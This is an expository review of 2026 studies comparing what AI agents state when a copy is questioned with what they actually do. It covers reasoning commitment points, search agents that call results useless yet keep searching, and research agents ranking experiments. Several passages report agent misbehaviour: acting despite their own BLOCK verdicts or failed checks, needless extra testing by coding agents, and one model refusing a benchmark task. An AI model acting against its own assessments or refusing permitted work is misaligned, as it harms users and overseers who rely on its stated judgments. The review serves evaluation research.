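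The average probability that forced answers gave to the agent's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The researchers define the *commitment point* as the earliest forced answer after which the preferred move never changes. If the preferred moves in a trace are right, up, right, up, up and up, the preference switches three times and the commitment point is the fourth answer. On average, the preferred move switched six times before the commitment point, which came at a median of 49% of the way through the trace. This point can be identified only after the reasoning ends. Even when a forced answer gave the eventual move a probability above 0.9, the preferred move changed later in 8.9% of cases.

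Before any reasoning, the move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.34, so an answer sampled from these probabilities would match it 34% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Answers given without reasoning heavily favored some moves. The average probability was 0.66 when the agent eventually went right, but 0.14 when it went up or down.

Low self-agreement may account for part of the mismatch. The paper doesn't report self-agreement, but its data would allow an estimate because many of the 1,276 decisions must have started from identical prompts. The grid has only 142 possible states, and the agent sees no history.

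The last forced answer matched the agent's move in every decision. This is weaker evidence for probes than it seems, because the forced answer and the move shared the same reasoning, which often already named the move. A copy that reasons for itself would write a different trace and might reach a different conclusion. The forced answer depended more on the reasoning than on the prompt. In a test that combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, it gave the move that went with the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that went with the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17.

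Some of the six switches probably reflect the method. Adding a neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move at 9.6% of the points tested, so small changes in the text can produce a switch without any new argument. Longer deliberation also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In a subset of 46 decisions, the researchers counted 182 changes from a move off the shortest path to one on it, and 161 in the opposite direction.

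### The belief–action gap before and after reasoning

The same researchers measured how well the agent's moves fit its own information, a question related to the knowing–doing gap. They trained readouts on the model's activations to estimate the agent's beliefs about where it was, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They also fitted a value for each state that best explained the agent's moves, much as Yamin and colleagues fitted costs to medical decisions. The *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the agent made, both calculated under the decoded belief. In a constructed example, going up has an expected value of 3.95 and going right has 2.47, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48.

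Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 for moves forced before any reasoning to 0.268 for moves made after it. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs, but the decoded beliefs also became less precise. In states that the readouts had not trained on, they identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Averaging over more possible positions can bring the expected values of the four moves closer together, which would shrink the gap even if the moves were no better.

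Comparing each move with the best move at every position the agent might be in gives a less favorable result. By this measure, expected loss fell from 0.681 to 0.582 overall, and from 0.700 to 0.670 in states new to the readouts. The values were also fitted separately before and after reasoning, so the two losses may not be on quite the same scale. In new states, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the quick moves, barely better than chance. The forced answers are better evidence that reasoning changed the agent's choice, because they don't depend on a decoded belief or a fitted value.

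### Predicting where the reasoning will lead

An evaluator can also ask the model for a quick prediction of what it will conclude after reasoning. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared this prediction with an ordinary quick answer on 196 two-option ethical dilemmas. They generated 750 dilemmas about conflicts such as loyalty versus truth and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed strongly.

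Each model gave its probabilities for the two options in three ways. In the first, it answered immediately. In the second, it was told not to solve the dilemma yet, but to predict the probabilities its "future self" would give after step-by-step reasoning. In the third, it reasoned step by step before answering, and the researchers averaged ten such answers. They used KL divergence to measure how far the immediate answer and the prediction each were from the reasoned answer.

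For GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the reasoned answer than the quick answer was. All three answers are statements without consequences. A model's stated answers can therefore differ merely because it reasoned in one case and not in the other, and an evaluator who saw only the quick and the reasoned answers might mistake the difference for a stated–revealed gap.

The result is less conclusive about whether GPT-5.2 could predict its own reasoned answer. KL divergence penalizes confident errors heavily. If the reasoned answer gives option A a probability of 60%, a quick answer of 95% has a divergence of 0.56, while a prediction of 50% has a divergence of only 0.02. A prompt that only made the model more cautious could therefore also have improved the score. Unlike Blandfort and Pawar, Naphade and colleagues do report that models predicted their own behavior better on average than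 other models did, but their comparison covered four quite different tasks and did not include GPT-5.2.

When an agent is probed at a frozen state, the timing of the question and the amount of reasoning allowed can both cause a mismatch. An evaluator can test this by letting the scratch copy reason as the agent does before it answers. If the agreement rate then rises to about the level of self-agreement, the missing reasoning explains the mismatch better than a difference between what the agent endorses and what it does. If a clear mismatch remains, the evaluator has to look for another cause, such as the wording of the question.

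### Choices that settle early

The grid-world study used one small model, and the commitment point comes earlier in some models than in others. Scalena and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning in three open-weight models, using mathematics, logic and science problems. They located the *commitment boundary*, the sentence after which the model's confidence rises most. On average, gpt-oss-20b reached it 43% to 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the problem set, which is consistent with the grid-world result. Gemma-4-26B reached it after only 13% to 23%.

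The change was also more abrupt than in the grid world. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. But the researchers excluded problems that the model solved without reasoning or where reasoning added little confidence. The results therefore describe how a model settles on an answer when reasoning matters, not how often a quick answer would have been enough.

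Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept such cases in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They forced answers throughout the reasoning of three Qwen3 models. For the smallest, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. When the task was to select one tool from a fixed set, it almost never changed. Brief switches, in which the model returned to its earlier answer within a few sentences, were common in multiple-choice and numerical questions, so the researchers counted a change only if it lasted several sentences. The same rule would probably lower the count of six switches in the grid world.

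*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from activations. It trained a readout to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. The readout's predictions before the first word of reasoning and at the end agreed more than 80% of the time. Adding a signal to the activations to push the model towards or away from a tool call also changed many decisions, so the early signal is probably part of what determines the choice. However, the readout is not the model's own answer, and a model asked at that moment might reply differently.

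A quick probe may thus be adequate when an agent chooses between calling a tool and replying. Answers to open questions change more with reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the immediate answer to forecasting questions matched the model's most common reasoned answer 67% of the time in one test set and 56% and 64% in two others, still well above the 34% for the grid world.

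Models usually need the reasoning to calculate correctly. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small model stopped after its first step on school mathematics problems could give under 5% of the answers it eventually got right, and accuracy rose gradually with each step. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models adding long numbers sometimes gave the right answer early, then changed it, and settled on the right answer only near the end of the trace. Finding the shortest path in a grid is more like these tasks than like choosing a tool.

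More reasoning can also leave a wrong answer unchanged. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a model had to choose between walking and driving, and driving was correct. It chose to walk in 194 of 210 attempts, and a 4,096-token reasoning budget barely helped. The quick answer would have predicted the reasoned one almost perfectly, although both were wrong.

### Agents that must remember what happened

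The grid-world agent saw everything it needed at each step, but most agents have to work out the current situation from their history. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system in which the agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. A background process occasionally switched a file's lock and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always infer whether a file was locked by counting the changes to it in its history.

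When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. An evaluator who asked the reasoning agent for an immediate choice would therefore be testing something much closer to the agent that acts without reasoning. Asking about the facts instead would not solve the problem, because without reasoning the model's answers about a lock tended to favor the outdated value.

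An agent's earlier notes can also lead it to a wrong answer when it answers without new reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then had the background process lock it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the note was still in the prompt and in 10 when it was not. An agent probed late in a run without new reasoning might therefore repeat a conclusion that it would have revised if it had reasoned again. Even with reasoning, the agent moved the file in 21 of the 75 cases, so reasoning again did not reliably correct the error.

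When nothing important has changed, an agent's earlier reasoning can be enough for it to choose its next actions. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took successful runs of Qwen3.5-9B in simulated science experiments and online shopping, deleted all the reasoning after a chosen step, and kept the actions and results. The model then chose each later action again without new reasoning. Some passages of earlier reasoning let it recover only the next action, while others were enough for several steps. The reliability of a quick probe can therefore vary within a single run, so testing a few convenient steps may not show how reliable it is at the rest.

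Even a completed trace may not fully determine the action. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that when an agent's reasoning was kept fixed and its tool call was regenerated, the reasoning did not determine the exact call. The grid world's perfect match at the end of the trace depended on having only four possible moves, whereas a search agent still has to word its query.

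## Questioning copies of a run at every step

In most of the experiments so far, either no agent was running or the researchers did not continue the run after their question. Zhang and colleagues questioned copies of an agent at every step of a run and also recorded what the agent itself did next. They wanted to find out whether an agent that recognizes a failing source, such as the broken search tool in the earlier example, stops relying on it, and if not, why.

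### A search tool that fails on schedule

The questions come from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer depends on facts from two encyclopedia articles. Each question has its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. The broken tool's paragraphs come from other questions' libraries, so they are almost certainly useless. The agent's final answer counts as one of its eight actions.

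The researchers ran each of the 300 test questions under six conditions and averaged success over all six. The tool never recovered in one condition and recovered after one, two or three failures in three others. In the remaining two, it either always worked or worked for the first two results and then failed permanently.

The experiments covered seven agents. Four were open-weight models, three with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B) and one larger (Qwen3-32B). These four wrote a short thought before each action but did not use a long reasoning mode. The other three were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search tool.

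### Calling a result useless and searching again

After each result, the researchers asked a scratch copy of the agent whether that result was useful. Every model whose judgments they recorded labeled a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the models were not simply labeling everything useless, because when they first retrieved a paragraph with a needed fact, they labeled it useful 77% to 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B labeled such paragraphs useful only 57% of the time. Search-R1 labeled 89% of real results useless, so its judgments carry little information.

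The agents also often commented on a result in their next thought. At the sampled decision points where they did, the comment matched the scratch copy's reply 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. For this simple question, asking a copy gave about the same judgment as the agent reached without being asked.

The table covers questions where the source was permanently broken and the agent's copies judged five results in a row useless. The last column shows how often the agent then gave an answer before its actions ran out.

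| Agent | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

Five of the seven agents therefore answered on at most 7% of such questions. Search-R1 answered on 18%, and Claude Sonnet 5, which is not in the table, did so even more often. Qwen2.5-7B has fewer questions in the table because it often answered after one or two results.

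The row for Claude Haiku 4.5 takes its judgments from a run in which the harness forced the model to answer after the fifth useless result, and its actions from a run without that rule. The harness left the conversation unchanged until the rule applied, so the two runs were probably similar up to that point, though not necessarily identical.

An agent that calls the last paragraph useless does not contradict itself by searching again with a better query, and after one or two failures that is often the right move. Whether the agents should have stopped after five depends on what they would have gained by answering.

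### What answering would have achieved

The researchers copied the history at a decision point, told the agent to give its final answer immediately from that copy, and scored the answer. This *answer-now branch* shows the outcome of the option the agent rejected, while the recorded run shows the outcome of the option it chose from the same history.

The researchers compared an answer-now branch with the agents' own runs, starting from the first point where an agent had judged five results in a row useless. For the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the answer-now branch was right 15% to 17% of the time. The agents' own runs, which almost always continued, succeeded 0.5% to 6.5% of the time and used about 2.5 more tool calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have gained much more from answering at that point, since it was right on 114 of 284 questions (40%) when the harness forced it to answer.

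The advantage of answering depends on how the researchers designed the failures. In the main experiment, no source recovered after more than three failures, so continuing after five was nearly hopeless, but the agents could not know this. In a separate test where the source recovered after exactly five failures, forcing Qwen3-8B to answer after five useless results cut its success rate from 41% to 20%.

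An agent may also recognize that a result is useless but still expect the next search to succeed. The researchers therefore asked agents on scratch copies for their chances of success and compared these estimates with the outcomes of the recorded runs and the answer-now branches. Of the three models tested this way, Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated them.

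Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of the 595 decision points (5%) where its own reports favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 (11%). These are the study's most direct examples of agents acting against their own assessments, but the percentages are not agreement rates, because they leave out every point where the report did not favor answering. Llama-3.1-8B searched to the end on nearly all of the 300 questions with a permanently broken source, which gives about 2,000 decision points in that condition alone. Its reports can have favored answering at only a minority of them, and at the rest it usually kept searching, so its agreement rate over all decision points would be far higher than 5%.

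The researchers never asked a scratch copy which action it would take next. The closest they came was to ask for the odds of success and a preference, after telling the copy that it had an unspecified number of tool calls left. If asked to predict its next action, an agent that thought answering now was the better choice might still have correctly said that it would search again.

### Stopping late and stopping on evidence

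Suppose an agent ignores its results and always answers at its sixth action. If its source is permanently broken, the number of useless results equals the number of steps taken, so the agent never answers after one or two useless results and always answers after five. It seems to stop because evidence has built up. The researchers' original measure did not separate the effect of evidence from the effect of step count. It subtracted the chance of answering after one or two useless results from the chance after four or five, and a simulated agent that followed this fixed rule scored +0.5.

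The *time-matched contrast* avoids the problem by comparing histories of the same length. It is the probability that the agent answers when it has judged every result so far useless, minus the probability that it answers when it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. In an invented set of 200 histories with five results each, all five results were judged useless in 100 histories. In the other 100, the second was judged useful and the next three useless. An agent that always answers after five results does so in all 200, so its contrast is 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that answers only after five useless results in a row does so in the first 100 but not the others, so its contrast is 1 − 0 = 1.

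The researchers computed this difference after three, four, five and six results, excluding the final action, which is the agent's last chance to answer. They combined the steps with the Mantel–Haenszel method, which weights each step by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of histories of each kind. Steps with many histories of both kinds therefore count most. For example, if one step has 40 histories of each kind and a difference of 0.2, and another has 30 of one kind, 10 of the other and a difference of 0.6, their weights are 20 and 7.5 and the combined difference is 0.31.

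All four open-weight models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 when left alone. These negative scores don't show that useless results made the models keep searching, because an agent that has already found a useful paragraph has a good reason to answer, which raises the second probability and lowers the contrast. The researchers therefore also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of earlier useful results from that of the current streak of useless ones. For the three smaller models, each further useless judgment lowered the chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

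### Telling the agent what it might not know

The agents may have lacked information that would have made them stop. The researchers tested this by adding possibly missing information to the prompt in different conditions and measuring the time-matched contrast in each.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
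| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission, budget and a countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Harness enforces the rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

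An agent may continue because it assumes that it must not answer without evidence. Telling the agents that they could answer from their own knowledge barely changed the success of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B began to stop early, but it did so whether or not the source was about to recover. When the source recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

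When the prompt stated the eight-action limit and the penalty for a missing answer, the three smaller models answered much more often on a broken source, but they gave 51% to 79% of those answers on the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the number of tool calls roughly doubled without improving success. Stating the budget still raised average success about as much as the enforced rule did for two of these models, and more for Qwen2.5-7B. Success rates alone therefore can't show whether an agent was responding to the evidence or to the deadline.

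In one set of runs, the researchers told the agents that each search or lookup cost 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1. The smaller models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on nearly every question with a broken source, and its average success rose from 0.52 to 0.66, above the 0.61 it reached under the enforced rule. The researchers had fixed some formatting problems before these runs, which gave them a slight advantage. A version of the contrast based on when the source actually failed was close to zero (+0.01), so the stated cost made the model answer more often, but not in response to the evidence.

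Telling the agents in words to follow the rule of answering after five useless results in a row partly worked for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The other two open-weight models answered early regardless of their judgments.

*Lost count.* In the earlier condition where the history included each judgment and a running count, the agents could not have lost track, but they still did not stop in response to the count.

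Without the search tool, the models had no way to find evidence, so the researchers added a backup tool that always worked. When the main tool was broken, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by the fourth action on 95% of questions, and Qwen3-8B on 73%. Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 17%, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. At least for Llama-3.1-8B, reluctance to answer without evidence cannot fully explain the continued use of a broken tool.

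### A harness that acts on the judgment

In the last row of the table, the harness makes the decision. When scratch copies reply "useless" five times in a row, it leaves the agent no action except answering. Any other reply resets the count to zero. The contrast in this row is positive because of this rule.

The rule raised average success across the six conditions by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the source recovered or never failed, the rule caused little loss of success. In 18 of 20 such tests, the researchers could rule out a loss of more than 5 points, and Qwen3-8B narrowly failed the other two. On a broken source, models typically answered at the sixth action whether the budget was eight or sixteen, except for Qwen2.5-7B, which often answered earlier on its own.

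For the three smaller models, success was 1.1 to 2.9 points lower when the harness labeled results useless at random, as often as the models did, instead of using the models' own judgments. But a simple detector that labeled a result useless when it shared few words with the question worked about as well as those judgments.

In another version, a keyword reader looked for a judgment in the first two sentences of the agent's thought, so the harness didn't have to ask a separate question. After five judgments of "useless", the harness discarded the agent's next search and told it to answer. For Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models, success was within 0.01 of that in the version with scratch copies. Qwen2.5-7B rarely wrote down a judgment, so the rule took effect on only 5% of its questions with a broken source.

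An evaluator who asked the model whether each result was useful could predict almost perfectly when a run under such a harness would stop searching. The match would come from the harness, and the same question would poorly predict the same model's behavior under a different harness.

### New questions and stronger models

The researchers defined the time-matched contrast after seeing earlier results on the same questions, so they might have chosen a measure that suited those data. To check, they fixed their predictions and then tested the models on 300 new questions. All nineteen planned tests passed. For the four open-weight models, the contrast was between −0.09 and −0.03 without the enforced rule and between +0.30 and +0.35 with it. The rule raised success by 3.0 to 6.1 points. After five useless judgments, the three smaller models answered on at most 3% of questions.

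Unrelated paragraphs are easy to recognize, but real search tools often return something close to the topic. When the failed results were on-topic paragraphs or the right pages with the key sentences removed, the models were less consistent in calling them useless (76% to 97% of the time). The agents answered after five judgments of "useless" on 2% to 23% of these questions, so the mismatch was less common but still occurred.

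Claude Sonnet 5 was partly an exception. It gave an answer on 69 of 100 questions with a permanently broken source, and the contrast based on actual failures was +0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.18. On the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect in a separate run, Claude Sonnet 5 without the rule used up all its actions on 29. Claude Haiku 4.5 had done so on 282 of 284. The researchers did not save most of Claude Sonnet 5's judgments, so they could not compute the contrast from its statements about the results. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the strongest model in the study, so it is unclear whether newer frontier models have the problem at all.

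Long reasoning made Qwen3-32B give up sooner. With its reasoning mode on, it answered on 97% of questions with a broken source, compared with 11% with the mode off. But when the source recovered after two failures, the reasoning model answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions. The data don't show whether reasoning also made the model respond to the evidence. Its contrast was +0.01, with a wide interval (−0.18 to +0.17) because few of its runs lasted long enough to compare.

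### Verdicts and actions in other agents

Other experiments from 2026 find similar mismatches at points where an agent should not go ahead. Chen and colleagues used pairs of states that differ in one safety fact. From each state, they asked the model for a verdict on a proposed action, ALLOW or BLOCK, and separately asked it to continue, recording its first response. In the unsafe states, GLM-4.7-Flash answered BLOCK 59.4% of the time and took the action 98.3% of the time. These rates are so high that the verdict and the action must have conflicted in at least 58% of cases. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same calculation gives at least 42%. The other four models also reacted less to the safety fact when they acted than when they judged. For Mistral Small, the fact changed the rate of BLOCK verdicts by 53.9 percentage points and the rate of taking the action by 37.7.

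Stronger models show a related failure. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on industrial data-analysis tasks in which a check determines whether the next analysis is valid. For example, an agent has to confirm that a measuring instrument is reliable before it analyzes the measurements. The benchmark includes different data for the same point in the workflow, so that the check passes in one version and fails in another. The models went on 92% of the time when they should have, and stopped or took another route 19% of the time when they should have. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly reported the result of the check, then ran the analysis that this result ruled out.

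Peng and colleagues compared the agents' actions with results the agents had computed themselves, rather than questioning copies of the agents. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with judgments written in the agents' thoughts. Peng and colleagues count a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent then disregards it. Experts who read a sample of the final reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped. Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop raised the top-scoring agent's accuracy from 23% to 79% at points where it should stop, but lowered it from 82% to 67% where it should continue. Twelve of the 13 models stayed below 50% accuracy at the points where they should stop.

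The mismatch can arise earlier, when an agent decides whether it needs a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds that models can recognize whether they need a tool and still decide wrongly whether to call one, and that prompting them for an explicit assessment of the need changes what they do.

### Asking a copy for the next tool call

Asking a copy of an agent for its next action can speed the agent up. If the copy produces the right tool call early, the system can run the tool while the agent is still reasoning. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) copied Qwen3-32B's conversation just as the model began to reason, made the copy write a tool call immediately, and compared that call with the one the agent eventually made.

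The copy named the right tool 74.6% to 99.6% of the time across five benchmarks, but the exact contents of the call matched much less often. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, the contents matched 7.6% of the time at the start of reasoning, 61.0% when the copy had 80% of the reasoning, and 97.5% at the end. The tool name is easier to predict, especially for an agent that nearly always searches, since a copy that names the search tool will usually be right. The method also can't represent a decision to call no tool, because the copy's reply has to begin with a call. On 11 turns in a customer-service benchmark, the agent chose not to use a tool and the copy produced a call anyway.

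Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, ran a similar test just before each tool call, with a short stock sentence in place of the agent's reasoning. Two models with 4 billion parameters predicted their own next call exactly in 25% and 27% of cases on search questions, and in 37% and 44% on airline customer-service tasks. Smaller models from the same families predicted at most 15% and 16% of these calls on search questions, and 25% and 33% on the airline tasks. Each agent thus predicted its own calls better than the smaller models did, unlike in Blandfort and Pawar's comparisons. But the smaller models were generally weaker, so a fair test would need another model of the same ability.

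Ji and colleagues then trained the models on their own runs, both to do the tasks and to predict their next call. For Qwen3-4B, exact matches rose from an average of 29% before any training to 61%, while success on the tasks stayed about the same. A low match rate between the copies' answers and the run can therefore come partly from a lack of practice with this kind of question.

Exact matches also depend on how consistently the agent words its own calls. Neither study reports how often two continuations match, but *The Replay Gap* (2026) measured how much they can differ. It restarted agents from recorded points in their runs, with one mismatch in 11,702 replayed actions. When the same model continued from the restored state, its later actions still differed from the original run. In one comparison, the average difference was 0.63 for a smaller model restarted early in the run and 0.19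 for a larger one, on a scale from 0 (identical sequences) to 1 (entirely different sequences).

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, repeatedly sampled the next action from identical states. In these states, a coding agent had already passed the required test and could either submit its work or keep testing, with the same final result. When the instructions didn't say how much checking was needed, four frontier models chose unnecessary work, mostly running the entire test suite, in 81% to 91% of the actions that tested, checked or submitted. When the instructions did say, GPT-6.1 Sol chose unnecessary work in 0.6% of samples, and GLM-5.3, which chose it most often, in 27.2%.

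The smaller model whose runs supplied these states was less consistent. It had done unnecessary work at 317 of them, but when the researchers sampled twelve new actions from each of those states, the model chose an appropriate action at least once in 264 of the 317. A single continuation would therefore be a poor basis for marking a probe answer of "submit" right or wrong at these states.

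## Stated judgment and actual choices in research agents

Research agents choose among hypotheses, experiments and research directions. A poor choice can use up days of computing before anyone notices, whereas an agent with a failing search tool wastes only a few tool calls by choosing badly. A limited search of preprints found no study that both asks a research agent for its next decision and lets it continue from the same point. Some researchers have collected agents' judgments about experiments, and others have observed how agents use a budget.

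### Ranking experiments that will all run

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments to show whether a research direction deserved more work. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several instances, which produced 415 experiments. For every experiment, the agent registered a hypothesis, an event that would count as success, such as a statistic passing a fixed threshold, and the probability of that event. It then ranked the five experiments by how worth pursuing they were. Other model instances tried to carry out every experiment, including those ranked last, and completed 412.

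Three auditing models then ranked the five experiments by research value, without knowing which model had proposed them. The agent's top choice was also the auditors' favorite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it did only 3 percentage points better than the experiment the agent had written first (confidence interval −8 to 15), so an evaluator who skipped the ranking question and took the first experiment would have done nearly as well. Agents ranked the experiment they had written first at the top in 47% of cases. The experiments written first were also the most predictable. Of these, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had drawn up from the paper alone, compared with 35% of those written fifth.

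The auditors had seen the results and tended to rank sound experiments higher when the registered event had occurred, mostly because those experiments gave clearer evidence. The agents also ranked likely successes higher, with the event occurring for 47% of their top choices and 29% of their last ones. Some of the 38% match may therefore reflect a shared preference for experiments that come out as planned.

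Kanke also tested whether an agent forecasts its own experiments better than an outsider. The outsider was a fresh instance of the same model that saw only the paper and the five registrations. A scratch copy would also have had everything the agent had read and reasoned. Kanke compared the forecasts using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not.

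The agents scored 0.192 on average, clearly better than the 0.240 scored by always forecasting the event rate for the other papers. But they were only 0.006 better than the fresh instances (confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse), so the agents' own reading and literature search did not measurably improve their forecasts. Kanke cautions that the design may partly explain this, because each registration had to be complete enough for another model to carry out.

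The agents also knew that every experiment would run. The prompt included this statement before they proposed experiments and again before they ranked them: "All five will be implemented and run, each with the same limits." Ranking an experiment last therefore did not keep it from running. The ranking shows which experiments an agent considers best, but not which one it would choose if it had money for only one. It might then choose a safe experiment to be sure of a result, or a riskier one that it had ranked third. Kanke acknowledges that an agent may reason more about a ranking that decides what runs. Each combination of model, paper and team setup ran only once, so it is unknown how often an agent would repeat its ranking.

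The agent's choice of five experiments to propose did have consequences, because any it left out never ran. The prompt called for novel research with outcomes that were not obvious in advance. Reviewing models classified 66% of the experiments as building on the paper, 24% as checking one of its claims and 5% as opening a new direction. Before searching the literature, each agent had to write down the directions it was considering. Comparing those notes with the experiments it later registered would show whether its choices matched its stated plan, although something it read in between could justify a change.

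### Choices that spend a budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed machine-learning problem and a budget of 40 hours on one GPU. The model describes one experiment at a time, and a second model, the same for every model tested, writes the code and runs it. Each experiment uses part of the budget, and the model under test sees the results before it designs the next one.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with the best of at least two human experts per task. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 over eight tasks. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of these tasks and had a multiplier of 2.30 over the other seven, with a wide confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37). These figures measure long sequences of choices. A model can recover from a poor experiment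 by learning from its result, so a high multiplier does not show that any particular decision was good.

Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 recorded experiments, given each experiment's description and the earlier results from the same run. They divided each prediction's error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run and capped the result at 2. Always predicting the most recent score gives an average error of 0.608, while random variation in training and scoring makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models' average error is about halfway between these two values.

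The prediction error has fallen steadily, by about 0.05 per year, while the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These trends don't establish that models are learning to choose experiments faster than they are learning to predict them, because the two scales are not comparable and the models' final scores relative to the experts' also show no recent acceleration.

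The predictions also can't show whether a model runs the experiments it expects to do best, because other models and human experts had proposed many of them. A model's choices shouldn't always match its predictions anyway, since a good researcher may run an experiment with an uncertain outcome because the result will be more informative, and skip one whose high score is easy to predict.

Some runs contain statements that an evaluator could check against later actions. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. An evaluator could count how often the model stopped when its own condition was met. In the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely abandoned an idea while an experiment was running and usually canceled only because of bugs.

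Replaying recorded research gives an agent's choices consequences without running new experiments. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), an agent working on recommender systems picks up to 20 experiments from a graph of completed ones. Each pick uses up part of the budget, reveals the recorded results and can unlock further experiments. A policy that followed a fixed rotation and let the agent choose only among the candidates remained competitive. A replay can include only experiments that someone has already run, so it can't show whether an agent would prefer a new idea.

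### Rejected drafts and small revisions

The agents in TasteVal could use a validation score to judge how well each experiment had worked, and progress is harder to judge without one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied projects with no such score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One agent had to find out whether researchers can control a language model's persona by changing its weights, and the other had to detect when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable on new data. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for model calls and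 separate GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results and rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

The agents could send drafts to a reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over fifteen rounds (Kirgis and colleagues write "dozens" elsewhere), the reviewer never accepted a draft and mostly returned "Weak Reject". In response, the agents narrowed their claims, added caveats and ran more checks. Neither started over with a new approach, although both could have launched subagents with a clean context to do so.

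The pattern resembles that of the search agents that called a result useless and searched again. But unlike a scratch copy, the reviewer did not have the history of the run, so its verdict was not necessarily the working agent's own view. The agent also saw the verdict before continuing, whereas it would not have seen a scratch copy's reply. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and Kirgis and colleagues think both agents gave this too much weight. The agents also had to produce a paper and had no option to report that the project had failed.

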